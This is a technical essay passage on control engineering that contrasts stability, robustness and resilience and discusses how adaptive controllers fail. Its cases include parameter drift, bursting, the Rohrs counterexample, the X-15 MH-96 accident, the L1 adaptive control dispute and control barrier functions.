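The result does not mean that every LQG loop is fragile. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) derives a bound on the model error that a given LQG loop tolerates, but the bound depends on that loop's constants. Doyle concluded that, in practice, designers have to test the margins of each design. The problem still occurs. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) compares LQG controllers with the hand-tuned one used at the LIGO detectors. Every LQG controller that beat the hand-tuned one on both measures of performance had a poor phase margin, and adding an H-infinity bound to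 the design improved the margins.

### Robust but unable to recover, and the reverse

With k fixed at 10 and no delay, the three-equation example is stable for every a from 1 to 5. If damage then permanently changes a to 12, x grows at a rate of 2 per second and does not recover. The adaptive version, starting from x = 0.1 and k = 3 with γ = 1, lets x grow to 9 and then returns it to zero. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, neither version would work, because no gain can stabilize the system when a is 12.

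*Modeling social resilience* (Schweitzer, Andres and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a reactor whose tank can withstand high pressures and temperatures. Some engineers call such a reactor resilient, but the tank is robust but not resilient, because it cannot return to a working state once it has exploded.

Their example of the opposite case is the Internet on 11 September 2001. The attacks cut transatlantic cables that ended in the basement of the World Trade Center and disabled a nearby exchange point that handled 70 per cent of transatlantic traffic. Global routing was working normally within a few hours. The hardware in Manhattan was easy to damage, but the service recovered quickly because the network sent traffic along spare routes. The recovery therefore depended on some robustness elsewhere in the network.

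Kott and Abdelzaher (2016) argue in *Resiliency and Robustness of Complex, Multi-Genre Networks* that a physical system with little robustness has little chance to recover, because physical damage is often irreversible. A database, by contrast, can easily restore an earlier version of itself, so its robustness and its ability to recover are nearly independent.

A model with two modes, working and failed, separates robustness from resilience. In *Disentangling Resilience from Robustness*, Zhu and Başar associate robustness with a low probability of moving from working to failed, and resilience with a high probability of moving back. Suppose one system has an hourly probability of 0.001 of failing when it is working and 0.01 of recovering when it has failed, while another has probabilities of 0.05 and 0.5. Both work 91 per cent of the time, but the first runs for an average of 1,000 hours before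 failing and then stays down for an average of 100, while the second averages 20 hours running and two hours down. Users of a website might prefer the second, but the first may be better for a power station that takes days to restart.

### Which implications hold

Some inferences between the criteria are valid, but only under conditions that people often leave unstated.

| Known fact | What follows | Condition | What does not follow |
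|---|---|---|---|
| Every system in a set is stable | The design model is stable | The set contains the design model | Recovery from a change outside the set |
| A fixed linear loop is asymptotically stable | It tolerates some change in its constants | The change is small enough | A margin of any useful size |
| An equilibrium is asymptotically stable | The state returns after a push | The push stays within the basin of attraction and the equations do not change | A quick return, or a small excursion on the way |
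| A fixed linear loop is asymptotically stable for every parameter value in a set | The state returns after the parameter jumps | The new value is in the set and then stays constant | Stability while the parameter keeps switching |
| A system recovers in time from every disruption on a list | It is robust, with timely recovery as the requirement | Someone fixed the list and the deadline beforehand | Stability of the original equilibrium |

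The adaptive example illustrates the last row, because without delay it recovers from every push even when its equilibrium is unstable.

### A parameter jump in the running example

Suppose that the example has x = 0.1 and k = 3 when a jumps from 1 to 5. The gain was large enough before the jump and is now too small, so x grows until k has caught up with a. The quantity γx² + (k − a)² stays constant along each path, and just after the jump it equals 0.01γ + 4. The error peaks when k reaches 5, and the gain stops rising when x has returned to zero. Therefore

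peak error = √(0.01 + 4/γ), final gain = 5 + √(4 + 0.01γ).

| Adaptation rate γ | Peak error | Time until x is back at 0.1 | Final gain | Delay margin at the final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.7 s | 7.0 | 0.158 s |
| 100 | 0.22 | 1.3 s | 7.2 | 0.154 s |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.04 s | 15.2 | 0.086 s |

All three designs are provably stable when the loop has no delay, but they differ twentyfold in peak error and almost a hundredfold in recovery time. The design that recovers fastest loses its robustness to delay in the process, because its gain ends at 15.2, above the limit of 12.7 that applies when a is 5 and the loop has a delay of 0.1 seconds.

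Raising γ from 1 to 100 cuts the peak error ninefold and barely reduces the delay margin, whereas raising it from 100 to 10,000 halves the peak error and nearly halves the margin. A fixed gain of 10 does better than the fastest adaptive design on both measures. Its error shrinks from the moment of the jump, and its delay margin is 0.121 seconds. But to use a fixed gain of 10, the designer must know in advance that a will not go much above 5.

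These figures neglect the delay during the transient. In the last row x recovers in 0.04 seconds, which is less than the delay, so a real loop could not behave this way. If the measurements taken just before the jump all equal 0.1, the adaptive law raises k by 100 per second until newer measurements arrive. After a tenth of a second k has reached 13, which is above the limit of 12.7, and it cannot fall. At the slower rates, the delay makes x grow at about 2.7 per second instead of 2 while k is near 3, so the true peaks are higher than the table shows. Only a simulation that includes the delay could show whether those gains settle below the limit.

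### Bode's integral

For fixed linear loops, a theorem by the engineer Hendrik Bode limits what any design can achieve. Feedback multiplies a disturbance of frequency ω by |S(jω)|, where S = 1/(1 + L). If the loop is stable, and L falls off fast enough at high frequencies, then

∫ ln|S(jω)| dω = π × (sum of the real parts of the plant's unstable eigenvalues), integrating from 0 to ∞.

The logarithm of the sensitivity function's magnitude is negative at frequencies where feedback reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. For a stable plant, the negative and positive areas under its curve are equal, so reducing disturbances at some frequencies requires amplifying them at others, which engineers call the waterbed effect. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (2019), which treats discrete-time loops, quotes the control engineer Gunter Stein's name for it, "conservation of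 sensitivity dirt". For an unstable plant, the positive area must be larger than the negative one. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (2016) proves a related trade-off for the loop's response to measurement noise.

In the running example, the integral equals πa for any fixed stabilising gain and any nonzero delay. Suppose that feedback must cut disturbances to a tenth at all frequencies below 1 radian per second, and that the hardware has no effect above 10. The amplification must then fit between 1 and 10. If a is 1, |S| must reach at least 1.8 somewhere in that range. If a is 5, it must reach at least 7.4, which brings L within 0.14 of −1 and leaves very little margin. A jump in a therefore makes the task harder for every fixed linear controller, however well tuned.

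The LQR is an apparent exception to the rule because its |S| never exceeds 1, which is possible because its L falls off only in proportion to 1/ω. Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in a continuous-time paper also titled *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, show that the integral depends on how much faster the closed loop is than the plant alone. In the example without delay, the integral equals π(2a − k)/2, which a designer can make as negative as desired by raising k. Any delay removes this freedom. The theorem also requires constant gains, so it applies to an adaptive loop only once the gains have settled.

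### The "robust yet fragile" thesis

Csete and Doyle (2002) argue in *Reverse Engineering of Biological Complexity* that much of the complexity in organisms and advanced technology exists to provide robustness against common uncertainties. The same complexity makes these systems vulnerable to rare but severe problems, such as cascading failures, and this vulnerability may not show in normal operation.

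Scale-free networks, in which a few nodes have very many links and most have few, are a standard example. Kott and Abdelzaher describe a result by Albert, Jeong and Barabási that such networks withstand random failures better than more uniform networks do, because a random failure usually hits a node with few links. An attacker who removes the best-connected nodes does far more damage.

The thesis that total robustness is fixed is open to several objections. Bode's integral applies to linear loops with constant gains, and no comparable theorem covers robustness of every kind. Extra resources can improve several qualities at once. Spare capacity in a power grid, for example, makes cascades less likely and repairs faster. Kott and Abdelzaher report that a cautious design, slightly below the optimum, is more likely to avoid disaster than the optimal one, so some of the fragility comes from pursuing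 the last bit of performance. In the mathematical model of groups of people in *Struggling with change* (2022), robustness and adaptivity trade off against each other only for some parameter values. The thesis is also difficult to test, because anyone who tries enough disturbances will find a weakness in any system. It is more useful as advice to look for new weaknesses after each improvement than as a conservation law.

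### Does resilience restate stability?

Mayar, Carmichael and Shen (2022), in *Stability and Resilience*, call the main kinds of resilience a reinvention of closed-loop stability. Zhu and Başar hold that resilience is distinct, as do Proverbio and colleagues. The disagreement arises partly because Mayar and colleagues compare resilience with stability, whereas Zhu and Başar compare it with robustness, so both could be right.

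Mayar and colleagues define a resilient system as one that responds to disturbance and change through feedback, and either returns to its starting state or form or moves to another suitable one. The feedback may be passive, like the damping in a building, or active, like a controller or a manager's decisions. This definition ties resilience closely to stability, since stability theory already deals with feedback. It also leaves out whether anyone foresaw the disruption, which their opponents consider essential.

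Engineering resilience is dynamic stability. It has two parts, resistance to disturbance and speed of return. Stability theory can calculate both from a system's equations, but classifying a system as stable doesn't specify either. The two are separate quantities. In one of the paper's examples, a mass on a spring, the disturbance settles in 20 seconds with light damping, 3.5 seconds with critical damping and 8 seconds with twice the critical damping, so more resistance first speeds up the return and then slows it down.

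Ecological thresholds are a matter of structural stability, which concerns whether a system keeps the same pattern of equilibria when its parameters change. The opponents largely accept this premise. Proverbio and colleagues, for example, compare ecological resilience to the stability radius and to μ-analysis.

The main disagreement is over whether repair and reorganisation are active feedback. If an engineer can write equations for the damage, the repair crew and the crew's decisions, then they are, because rebuilding is one more feedback loop. Zhu and Başar are concerned with events outside the designer's knowledge, for which no such equations exist. Schweitzer and colleagues object that if repair by outsiders counts as part of the system, then every bridge rebuilt after a collapse was resilient.

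Robustness and resilience can overlap, which weakens the case for treating them as distinct. Zhu and Başar divide events into those that a system should withstand and those from which it should recover, but concede that the division is often a design choice. Operators commonly design a power system to survive the loss of any one node and recover from the loss of two. For a critical system, they may pay to withstand both, which makes the loss of two nodes a matter of robustness as well. The formal definitions of Proverbio and colleagues also generalise probabilistic robustness, so the two qualities overlap mathematically too.

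The distinction can still change a design. Zhu and Başar describe a designer who can spend a fixed budget on strengthening a network's links before a disruption or on repairing them afterwards. If the expected disruption is mild, the best plan is to build a strong network at the start. If it is catastrophic, it is best to build a minimal network and save the money for rebuilding. A designer who considered only how well the network withstands damage would not find the second plan.

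Mayar and colleagues are therefore largely right about the mathematics of known disruptions. But a stability requirement is not enough, because all three designs in the parameter-jump example would meet it. An engineer would also need to set limits on peak error and recovery time, whether or not they used the word "resilience".

### How usage differs between fields

Proverbio and colleagues compared how several disciplines use the three words.

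| Field | Stability | Robustness | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control theory | Paths stay near an equilibrium or converge to it | A property holds for a whole family of systems | Fault tolerance and readiness to recover, without an agreed formal definition |
| Ecology, biology, epidemiology | Speed of return to rest | Ability to absorb disturbances and persist | Distance from a tipping point, or ability to spring back |
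| Network science | An equilibrium persists | The network keeps its structural functions when links fail | Function continues when the dynamics change |
| Management | Steady performance, as opposed to growth | Insensitivity to uncertainty | Lost performance, then recovery |

Usage also varies within fields. Unlike most control theorists, Kott and Abdelzaher define robustness as maintaining performance after an *unexpected* event. In *Universal Resilience... Or Robustness*, Vesterby (2017) argues that Gao, Barzel and Barabási confuse the two words in a paper on networks. *The Need to Reconcile Concepts that Characterize Systems Facing Threats* identifies nine terms that people often use interchangeably, including safety, security and reliability.

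These differences can reverse a ranking of designs. In the parameter-jump example, a biologist who equates stability with speed of return would call the design with γ = 10,000 the most stable. It is also the most robust by Kott and Abdelzaher's definition, because its error grows least after the unexpected jump. But a control engineer concerned about delay would call it the least robust. A buyer who asked for "the most robust design" could receive any of the three, depending on the supplier's field and the disturbances the supplier had in mind.

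Vert and Sharpanskykh (2026), in *The Resilience of Complex Sociotechnical Systems*, collected 484 conceptualisations of resilience from 88 reviews and consider most of them complementary. They found four recurring elements: something of value, a harmful event, actions in response, and constraints on those actions. These elements also work as a checklist for writing a requirement. For the parameter jump, a buyer could ask that x stay below 0.5 when a rises from 1 to 5, and that the controller return x to 0.1 within two seconds by changing only its gain, while keeping a delay margin of at least 0.1 seconds. In the delay-free calculation, the design with γ = 1 fails the error and time requirements, the design with γ = 10,000 fails the delay margin requirement, and the design with γ = 100 meets all of them.

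## How adaptation can destabilise a system

The design with γ = 100 met every requirement in the parameter-jump example, but only because nothing disturbed it after the jump. A small steady disturbance of 0.5 would make the adaptive law keep raising the gain k. Within about six seconds, k would pass 12.7, the stability limit for a loop with a = 5 and a delay of 0.1 seconds.

### Parameter drift

Slower adaptation postpones the problem without removing it. Take the running example with a = 1 and γ = 1, and let a constant disturbance d = 0.5 push on the plant:

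dx/dt = (a − k)x + d, dk/dt = γx².

The gain changes slowly compared with x, so x stays close to the value at which the controller balances the disturbance, x = d/(k − a). Substituting this into the adaptive law gives dk/dt = γd²/(k − a)². If k starts near a, integration gives

(k − a)³ = 3γd²t = 0.75t.

The rise slows down but never stops.

| Time | Gain k | Error x | Delay margin if k froze |
|---|---|---|---|
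| 1 minute | 4.6 | 0.14 | 0.30 s |
| 10 minutes | 8.7 | 0.065 | 0.17 s |
| 30 minutes | 12.1 | 0.045 | 0.12 s |
| 62 minutes | 15.1 | 0.035 | 0.10 s |

Someone who recorded only x would see control improve for an hour. If the loop contains a delay of 0.1 seconds, it reaches its stability limit after 62 minutes, and small ripples then grow instead of dying out. Two minutes later, they are growing by about 7 per cent a second. Larger ripples raise k faster, and k cannot fall, so the loop does not recover.

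The stability proof does not exclude this, because it assumed that d was zero. With the disturbance included, the Lyapunov function changes at the rate

dV/dt = (a − k*)x² + dx.

For k* = 2 this is positive whenever x lies between 0 and 0.5, so V can rise indefinitely and no longer limits k. Without the unmodelled delay, the rising gain would do no harm because x would still tend to zero, so the danger comes from the disturbance and the delay together. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) described this kind of slow instability in the adaptation process as a new phenomenon, not observed in feedback systems with fixed parameters.

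### Bursting

Drift can also end in a brief failure followed by recovery, which engineers call bursting. It typically happens in controllers with several parameters during long quiet periods. Suppose that the plant is dy/dt = y + u, that the controller is u = −ky + lr, and that the output y should follow the command r according to dy/dt = −(y − r). The correct gains are k = 2 and l = 1. If both are too low by the same amount c, the loop becomes

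dy/dt = −(1 − c)(y − r).

As in Serrani's example, such errors don't show under a constant command, because y can stay exactly at r for every value of c. But a departure from r takes ten times as long to die out at c = 0.9 as at c = 0, and at c = 1.1 it grows.

The data do not prevent the two gains from drifting together, so a weak bias from noise, a disturbance or rounding errors can move them a long way. Once c passes 1, y moves away from r. The signals that the two gains multiply then differ, which provides the missing excitation, and the adaptive law returns the gains to values that work. The output settles, the excitation disappears and the drift can begin again, so a test that ends between two bursts in the output would not reveal the problem.

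### The Rohrs counterexample

In the early 1980s a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed that adaptive controllers with valid stability proofs could fail on an apparently easy plant. They set out the problem in Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982), *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, and a journal version followed three years later. The plant is

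dy/dt = −y + 2v, d²v/dt² + 30 dv/dt + 229v = 229u.

The designer knows only the form of the first equation and assumes that v equals u. The second equation describes the unmodelled dynamics, which resemble a fast, well-damped actuator. The reference model is dyₘ/dt = −3yₘ + 3r, and the controller is again u = −ky + lr. Under the designer's model, the correct gains are k = 1 and l = 1.5. A fixed controller with those gains is very robust, because the real loop stays stable until k exceeds 17.

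The adaptive laws are the standard ones from the stability proofs:

dk/dt = γey, dl/dt = −γer, with e = y − yₘ.

In the best-known simulation, the command is r = 0.3 + 1.85 sin(16.1t). At 16.1 radians per second, the plant and the unmodelled dynamics together delay a signal by 180 degrees, so the oscillating part of y moves opposite to that of r. The reference model delays it by only 79 degrees. As a result, e tends to be positive when the oscillation in y is positive, and negative when the oscillation in r is positive. Both laws then raise their gains on average, whatever values the gains have. The constant part of the command does not prevent this, because it constrains only one combination of the gains, and they can still rise together, as in bursting. When k passes 17, the loop becomes unstable, and the output and the gains diverge.

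The stability proofs assumed that the relevant transfer function was strictly positive real, which implies that its output lags its input by no more than 90 degrees at any frequency. The designer's first-order model satisfies this condition, but the real loop, with k = 1, violates it above 4.7 radians per second. The inventors of the MIT rule had relied on a similar 90-degree limit, and here the plant and the reference model differ in phase by 101 degrees. Kokotovic and colleagues pointed out that the positive-real assumption is not robust, because small unmodelled time constants are enough to violate it.

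In a doctoral thesis, Rohrs (1982) traced the weakness to an infinite-gain operator. The adaptive law adds up its input over time, so a small error that persists can produce an unlimited change in a parameter. In the running example, holding x at 0.1 raises k without bound. The small-gain argument applies only if every part of the loop has finite gain, so it cannot establish any tolerance of unmodelled dynamics here. Rohrs concluded that none of the algorithms examined could "be used with confidence in a practical control system design".

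The command is arguably artificial, because the reference model passes only 18 per cent of a signal at 16.1 radians per second and a designer could filter such commands out. But a designer cannot choose the disturbances, and Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, found that an unmeasured output disturbance at any frequency could destabilise the loop. The journal's editor noted that the paper had stirred discussion among adaptive-control researchers for years, and printed a commentary by Karl Åström after it. Georgiou and Smith later proved that a conventional adaptive controller has no robustness margin by one standard measure of the distance between systems.

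### Changes to the adaptive law

Annaswamy and Fradkov divide the responses into those that modify the adaptive law and those that keep the law but require persistent excitation. Three modifications to the running example, all with a disturbance of 0.5, show what each one costs:

| Adaptive law | Final gain | Lasting error | Delay margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original law | Rises for ever | Shrinks towards zero | Falls below 0.1 s after 62 minutes |
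| Dead zone: no adaptation while x is within 0.1 of zero | 6.0 | 0.10 | 0.24 s |
| Leakage: dk/dt = x² − 0.01k | 3.6 | 0.19 | 0.37 s |
| Projection: k may not exceed 12 | 12.0 | 0.045 | 0.12 s |

A dead zone switches adaptation off when the error is small enough that disturbances alone could cause it. In the example, k rises for nearly three minutes, until the disturbance holds x at 0.1, and then stops. The designer has to know roughly how large the disturbance can be. With a disturbance of 2 instead of 0.5, x would not fall to 0.1 until k reached 21, which is above the limit of 15.1.

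Leakage, which Ioannou and Kokotović developed, continually pulls the gain back towards zero. The gain settles where this pull balances the increase driven by the error, so k(k − 1)² = 25 and k is about 3.6. Leakage needs no bound on the disturbance, but it gives up exact regulation. Even with no disturbance, x cannot stay at zero, because the gain would then decay until it no longer stabilised the plant.

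That can produce a burst. Suppose the loop has settled at k = 3.6 and the disturbance then drops from 0.5 to one millionth. With x almost zero, the gain k decays and falls below 1 after a little over two minutes. This makes the loop unstable, but x is so small that its growth is hard to see for most of another minute. Then x rises rapidly to about 0.4 before k recovers. Later bursts are smaller, and x eventually settles near 0.1. The original law, without leakage, would have kept x near zero throughout.

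Projection restricts the gain to a range that the designer has chosen. In the version that Hussain and colleagues use, adaptation runs at full speed up to an inner limit k₁. Between k₁ and an outer limit k₂, the law multiplies any further outward movement by

(k₂² − k²)/(k₂² − k₁²),

which falls from 1 to 0 as k approaches k₂. Drift continues, but it stops at the limit. In the example k would reach 12 after about half an hour and stay there as long as the disturbance lasted. The designer therefore has to know a range of gains that suits every plant in the uncertainty set. If the set includes plants that need a gain above 15.1 and plants that cannot tolerate one, no such range exists.

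Hussain and colleagues observe that most earlier answers to Rohrs were qualitative or held only near a particular operating condition, and often depended on a persistently exciting command. Their own proof of boundedness does not require one.

Persistent excitation prevents drift only at frequencies where the model is accurate. The command in the Rohrs simulation has a constant and an oscillating part. This is formally rich enough to identify two gains, but the oscillation drives them away from their correct values. In the running example, excitation would worsen the drift, because the adaptive law treats every movement of x as an error and raises k.

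### The X-15 accident

The MH-96 was an adaptive controller that Honeywell built and NASA flew on one of its three X-15 research aircraft. Unlike the loops above, it was designed to work close to instability. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how a device called the gain changer raised the gain until the loop began to oscillate, then adjusted it to keep the oscillation below a preset size. In the running example with a delay of 0.1 seconds, such a device would hold k near 15.1. The method suited the X-15, which flew from dense air into almost none, because the controller could find a high gain without measuring the air.

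The method works only if oscillation reliably indicates excessive gain, and in flight it sometimes did not. At high altitude the control surfaces had little effect, so the gain rose to its maximum. It should have fallen as the aircraft returned to denser air, but slack in the mechanical linkages absorbed small movements and delayed the oscillation that would have lowered it. Pilot commands, turbulence and electrical noise had the opposite effect. They produced signals that the gain changer could not distinguish from an oscillation, so it reduced the gain when the pilot needed it.

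Large commands caused the most serious failure. They saturated the electronics, so the gain changer could not detect the oscillation and raised the gain further. The loop became unstable, and the oscillation grew until the control surfaces were moving at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. It then became a self-sustaining oscillation, called a limit cycle. The same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so saturation in pitch could leave the pilot with no control in roll, as happened briefly on two flights.

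The MH-96 was not a generally bad controller, though. It flew 65 times, and NASA judged it better than the fixed-gain controllers on the other two aircraft for flights outside the atmosphere. The last of the 65 was the fatal flight of Major Michael Adams on 15 November 1967. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
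| 10:30:07 | The X-15 leaves its carrier aircraft at 45,000 feet |
| 10:31:07 | The motor of a wingtip experiment starts arcing and disturbs the electrical system |
| 10:31:40 to 10:32:00 | Adams rocks the wings further than planned, and a slow drift in heading begins |
| 10:32:28 | Adams reports that the pitch and roll dampers have disengaged |
| 10:33:05 | Adams switches to direct manual control of the thrusters |
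| 10:33:53 | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin and enters an inverted dive |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 enters a limit cycle |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

The limit cycle helps to explain why the aircraft broke up after the spin had ended. It cannot explain the spin itself, which Adams reported 36 seconds before the limit cycle began. Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to structural loads from the oscillating control surfaces. NASA's 1971 account gives the controller a similar role. In that account, saturation removed damping and effective control, and the motions left over from the spin continued until the forces exceeded the aircraft's structural limits.

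Dydek and colleagues rebuilt the aircraft and the MH-96 in simulation. They modelled the electrical fault as a sudden 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface, 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft's heading drifted, and the drift paused at about 15 degrees near peak altitude before the aircraft departed from its path and spun. The gain changer entered a limit cycle. Unlike in the real flight, the wings did not rock excessively. The simulated aircraft also failed to recover from its spin as the real one had, probably because the simulation did not include the pilot's recovery technique.

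The simulation shows that such a fault could lead to a similar accident, but not that one caused Adams's accident. The 80 per cent loss was an assumption, and the simulated fault persisted, whereas the real electrical disturbance ended before Adams reported the spin. The model also replaced the pilot, who was reading faulty instruments, with a simple automatic controller. Dydek and colleagues describe limits on how far the control surfaces could move, but none on how fast, although NASA had identified the maximum rate as a factor in the instability.

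In simulation, the X-15 completed its flight despite the fault when a modern adaptive controller replaced the MH-96. In *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* (2007), Dydek concluded that all of the nearly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with modern controllers. One successful simulation of one assumed fault is too little evidence for that conclusion.

Later investigators attributed the accident to a wider range of causes. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the arcing precipitated the accident, and they identify management's failure to require environmental tests of experimental equipment as an underlying cause. They say the proximate cause was that neither the aircraft's design nor ground control alerted Adams to the control problems and false data. Ground controllers had seen erratic telemetry and heard Adams report malfunction lights, but kept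 telling him that the flight looked good. Barshi and colleagues think the aircraft would very likely have been recoverable if the controllers had aborted the mission.

Barshi and colleagues list the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate as a contributing factor, along with several of the pilot's actions. Adams did not correct the heading error, probably because he read an instrument as if it were in its usual display mode when it was in another. He also seems to have forgotten to disengage the MH-96 when he took manual control. Disengaging it would probably have prevented the limit cycle. But they place these errors in the context of a very high workload and unreliable controls. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) likewise connects the pilot's decisions to failures of the electrical power, flight control and instruments.

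A lecture by the control theorist Naira Hovakimyan puts more of the blame on adaptation, attributing the crash to a "stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller". This explanation is too simple, because the MH-96 had no proof of stability, and neither its limit cycle nor its lack of robustness explains the arcing, the misread display or the decision to continue. The accident is still relevant to adaptive control in general, because the gain changer relied on a signal that saturation could hide. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace accident up to then to kill a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

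### The dispute over L1 adaptive control

Hovakimyan and Chengyu Cao developed L1 adaptive control to make fast adaptation safe. *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues, 2011) is subtitled "Guaranteed Robustness with Fast Adaptation". This is a striking claim because faster adaptation greatly reduced the delay margin in NASA's simulations of a damaged aircraft.

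The idea is to estimate uncertainty quickly but act on the estimate only as fast as the hardware allows. Suppose that the plant of the running example should behave like dx/dt = −x. It can be written as

dx/dt = −x + u + h, with h = (a + 1)x + d,

where h collects everything the designer does not know. A predictor runs a copy of this equation alongside the plant, and the adaptive law adjusts an estimate ĥ until the prediction matches the measured x. Setting u = −ĥ would cancel the uncertainty, but it would also pass on every rapid change in the estimate. An L1 controller therefore puts a low-pass filter between the estimate and the plant:

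du/dt = −b(u + ĥ).

The bandwidth b sets how quickly u can follow. The designer chooses b using the L1 norm, the largest factor by which a stable linear system can magnify the peak of a signal. In this example, b = 10 satisfies the condition for every a from 0 to about 5.5.

What happens as adaptation becomes faster follows from a short calculation. If it is fast enough for ĥ to equal h at every moment, then ĥ = dx/dt + x − u. Substituting this into the filter makes u cancel on the right-hand side and leaves du/dt = −b(dx/dt + x). When the loop starts from rest, this integrates to

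u = −bx − b∫x dt.

This is a proportional-integral (PI) controller, one of the oldest and most common fixed controllers. With a = 1 and b = 10, its delay margin is 0.137 seconds. Raising the adaptation rate further brings the loop closer to this controller without driving the margin to zero, so the central claim of L1 control is correct in this example. The filter now determines the trade-off between performance and robustness, and raising b to 15 reduces the margin to 0.096 seconds.

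The strongest criticism rests on the same calculation. If fast adaptation only reproduces a fixed controller, an engineer could install that controller directly and check its margins by classical methods. Ortega and Panteley were among the critics who examined how L1 controllers stabilise a plant and where their performance is limited. Ioannou, Annaswamy and colleagues (2014), in *L1-Adaptive Control*, analysed a simple plant with measurable states and found that adding the filter to a standard adaptive controller worsened both performance and robust stability. *What is L1 adaptive control* adds that filters were not new in adaptive control, and that some comparisons favouring L1 are misleading because they do not show which change caused the improvement.

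The developers, a group at the University of Illinois, rejected these criticisms in a public statement. They called the theoretical claims of Ioannou and colleagues "plainly wrong" and offered detailed rebuttals of both that paper and the one by Ortega and Panteley. They do not deny the connection with PI control, and the university's *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control* derives an L1 controller from a PI controller by changing the error that it integrates and adding a filter. According to the Q&A, the integrator can then run as fast as the computer permits, which lets the controller compensate for rapid changes with performance bounds known in advance, and the approach extends to nonlinear plants that several methods of robust control cannot handle. The Q&A concedes that choosing the best filter remains an open problem.

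Flight tests support the practical case for L1 control. An L1 controller flew NASA's subscale model of a transport aircraft beyond the stall, as its speed dropped from 80 to 40 knots. It was the main controller and used a single set of parameters, with no gain schedule, and the pilot could fly the required tasks satisfactorily. The loop also stayed stable when L1 control was tested on a small unmanned aircraft with a flight version of the Rohrs problem.

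These flights show that an L1 controller can work well on a difficult aircraft, but not that adaptation was responsible, because a fixed controller with the same bandwidth might have performed almost as well. The PI equivalence above is exact only for infinitely fast adaptation and an ideal predictor, so real L1 controllers may behave differently from their fixed equivalents, especially on strongly nonlinear plants. Flying both controllers through the same stall on the same aircraft would measure that difference.

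## Keeping adaptation within safe bounds

Projection, leakage and dead zones limit how an adaptive law can change a controller's parameters, but they do not limit how far the plant's state can move while the controller is still adapting. In the parameter-jump example with γ = 1, x reached 2 before the gain had adjusted enough, so a plant that breaks at x = 1 would already have failed.

### Why learning and safety conflict

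Learning about the plant can conflict with keeping it within its limits. An adaptive controller needs informative data to learn, and the data are informative only if the plant moves enough to reveal its unknown parameters. The persistent excitation condition is the formal version of this requirement. But larger movements take the plant closer to its limits.

Suppose the plant is dx/dt = ax + u + d, and the designer knows only that a lies between 1 and 5 and that |d| never exceeds 0.5. Measuring x, dx/dt and u at one moment gives the value of a + d/x, which determines a to within 0.5/|x|. At x = 0.1 the uncertainty is ±5, which usually adds nothing to what the designer already knew. At x = 1 it is only ±0.5, so if x must not exceed 1, the most precise estimates of a come from measurements taken at that limit.

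Feldbaum's dual control, from 1960–61, treats controlling a plant and learning about it as a single problem of choosing inputs. According to *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015), ordinary adaptive control considers only past observations, whereas dual control also considers future ones. A dual controller may therefore probe the plant, accepting a small error now because the data will improve its later decisions. The best mixture of probing and caution is almost always too hard to calculate exactly, so engineers use approximations, which the term "dual control" now also covers.

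Each premise can fail. Good control may not require accurate parameters. In the three-equation example, k only has to become large enough. Noise may also supply the excitation without deliberate probing. In *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Schiffer and Janson (2024) prove that enforcing a safety limit on a noisy linear plant can provide "free exploration". In a 2025 paper with the same main title, they show that for plants with one state, learning is faster with the limit than without it whenever the limit affects the best controller, because the controller's response is then no longer a fixed multiple of the state.

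If the parameters are constant and the controller stores its data, it needs only one stretch of informative movement, and it can choose a time when the system is far from its limits.

### Safe sets and forward invariance

A safe set contains the states the system is allowed to visit. Engineers usually describe it with a function h that is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. If every path that starts in the set stays in it, the set is forward invariant and the system is safe with respect to that set.

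A stable system can still be unsafe. In the three-equation example, starting from x = 2 and k = 0 with γ = 0.5, x peaks at 2.45 before converging to zero, so it would leave a safe set of |x| ≤ 2.2. Taylor and Ames (2019), in *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, explain why proofs of adaptive stability permit this. The Lyapunov function adds the plant error to the parameter error, so the state may grow large as long as the parameter error shrinks enough to compensate. Conversely, a car that wanders from side to side within its lane forever is safe, although it never settles.

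### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is an h for which some available input always satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The system may approach the boundary, but it has to slow down as it gets closer. The condition implies h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), so h never becomes negative.

Take the plant above with a = 1 and no disturbance, and let the safe set be x ≤ 1, so that h = 1 − x. With α = 2, the condition becomes

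u ≤ 2(1 − x) − x.

Suppose a learning controller requests u = 1 to test the plant's response. At x = 0 the limit on u is 2, so the safety filter leaves the input unchanged. At x = 0.5 the limit is 0.5, so the filter halves the input. At x = 1 the limit is −1, and applying that input holds x constant. The filter always applies the permitted input closest to the requested one. With several inputs, it finds this by solving a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that a computer can solve hundreds of times a second.

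The filter needs a correct model, but no information about how the learning controller works. If a is really 5, the supposedly safe input of −1 at the boundary lets x grow at 4 per second.

### Shrinking and enlarging the permitted region

A robust filter allows for the worst plant and disturbance that the designer considers possible. If a may be as large as A, the limit for positive x is

u ≤ 2(1 − x) − Ax − 0.5.

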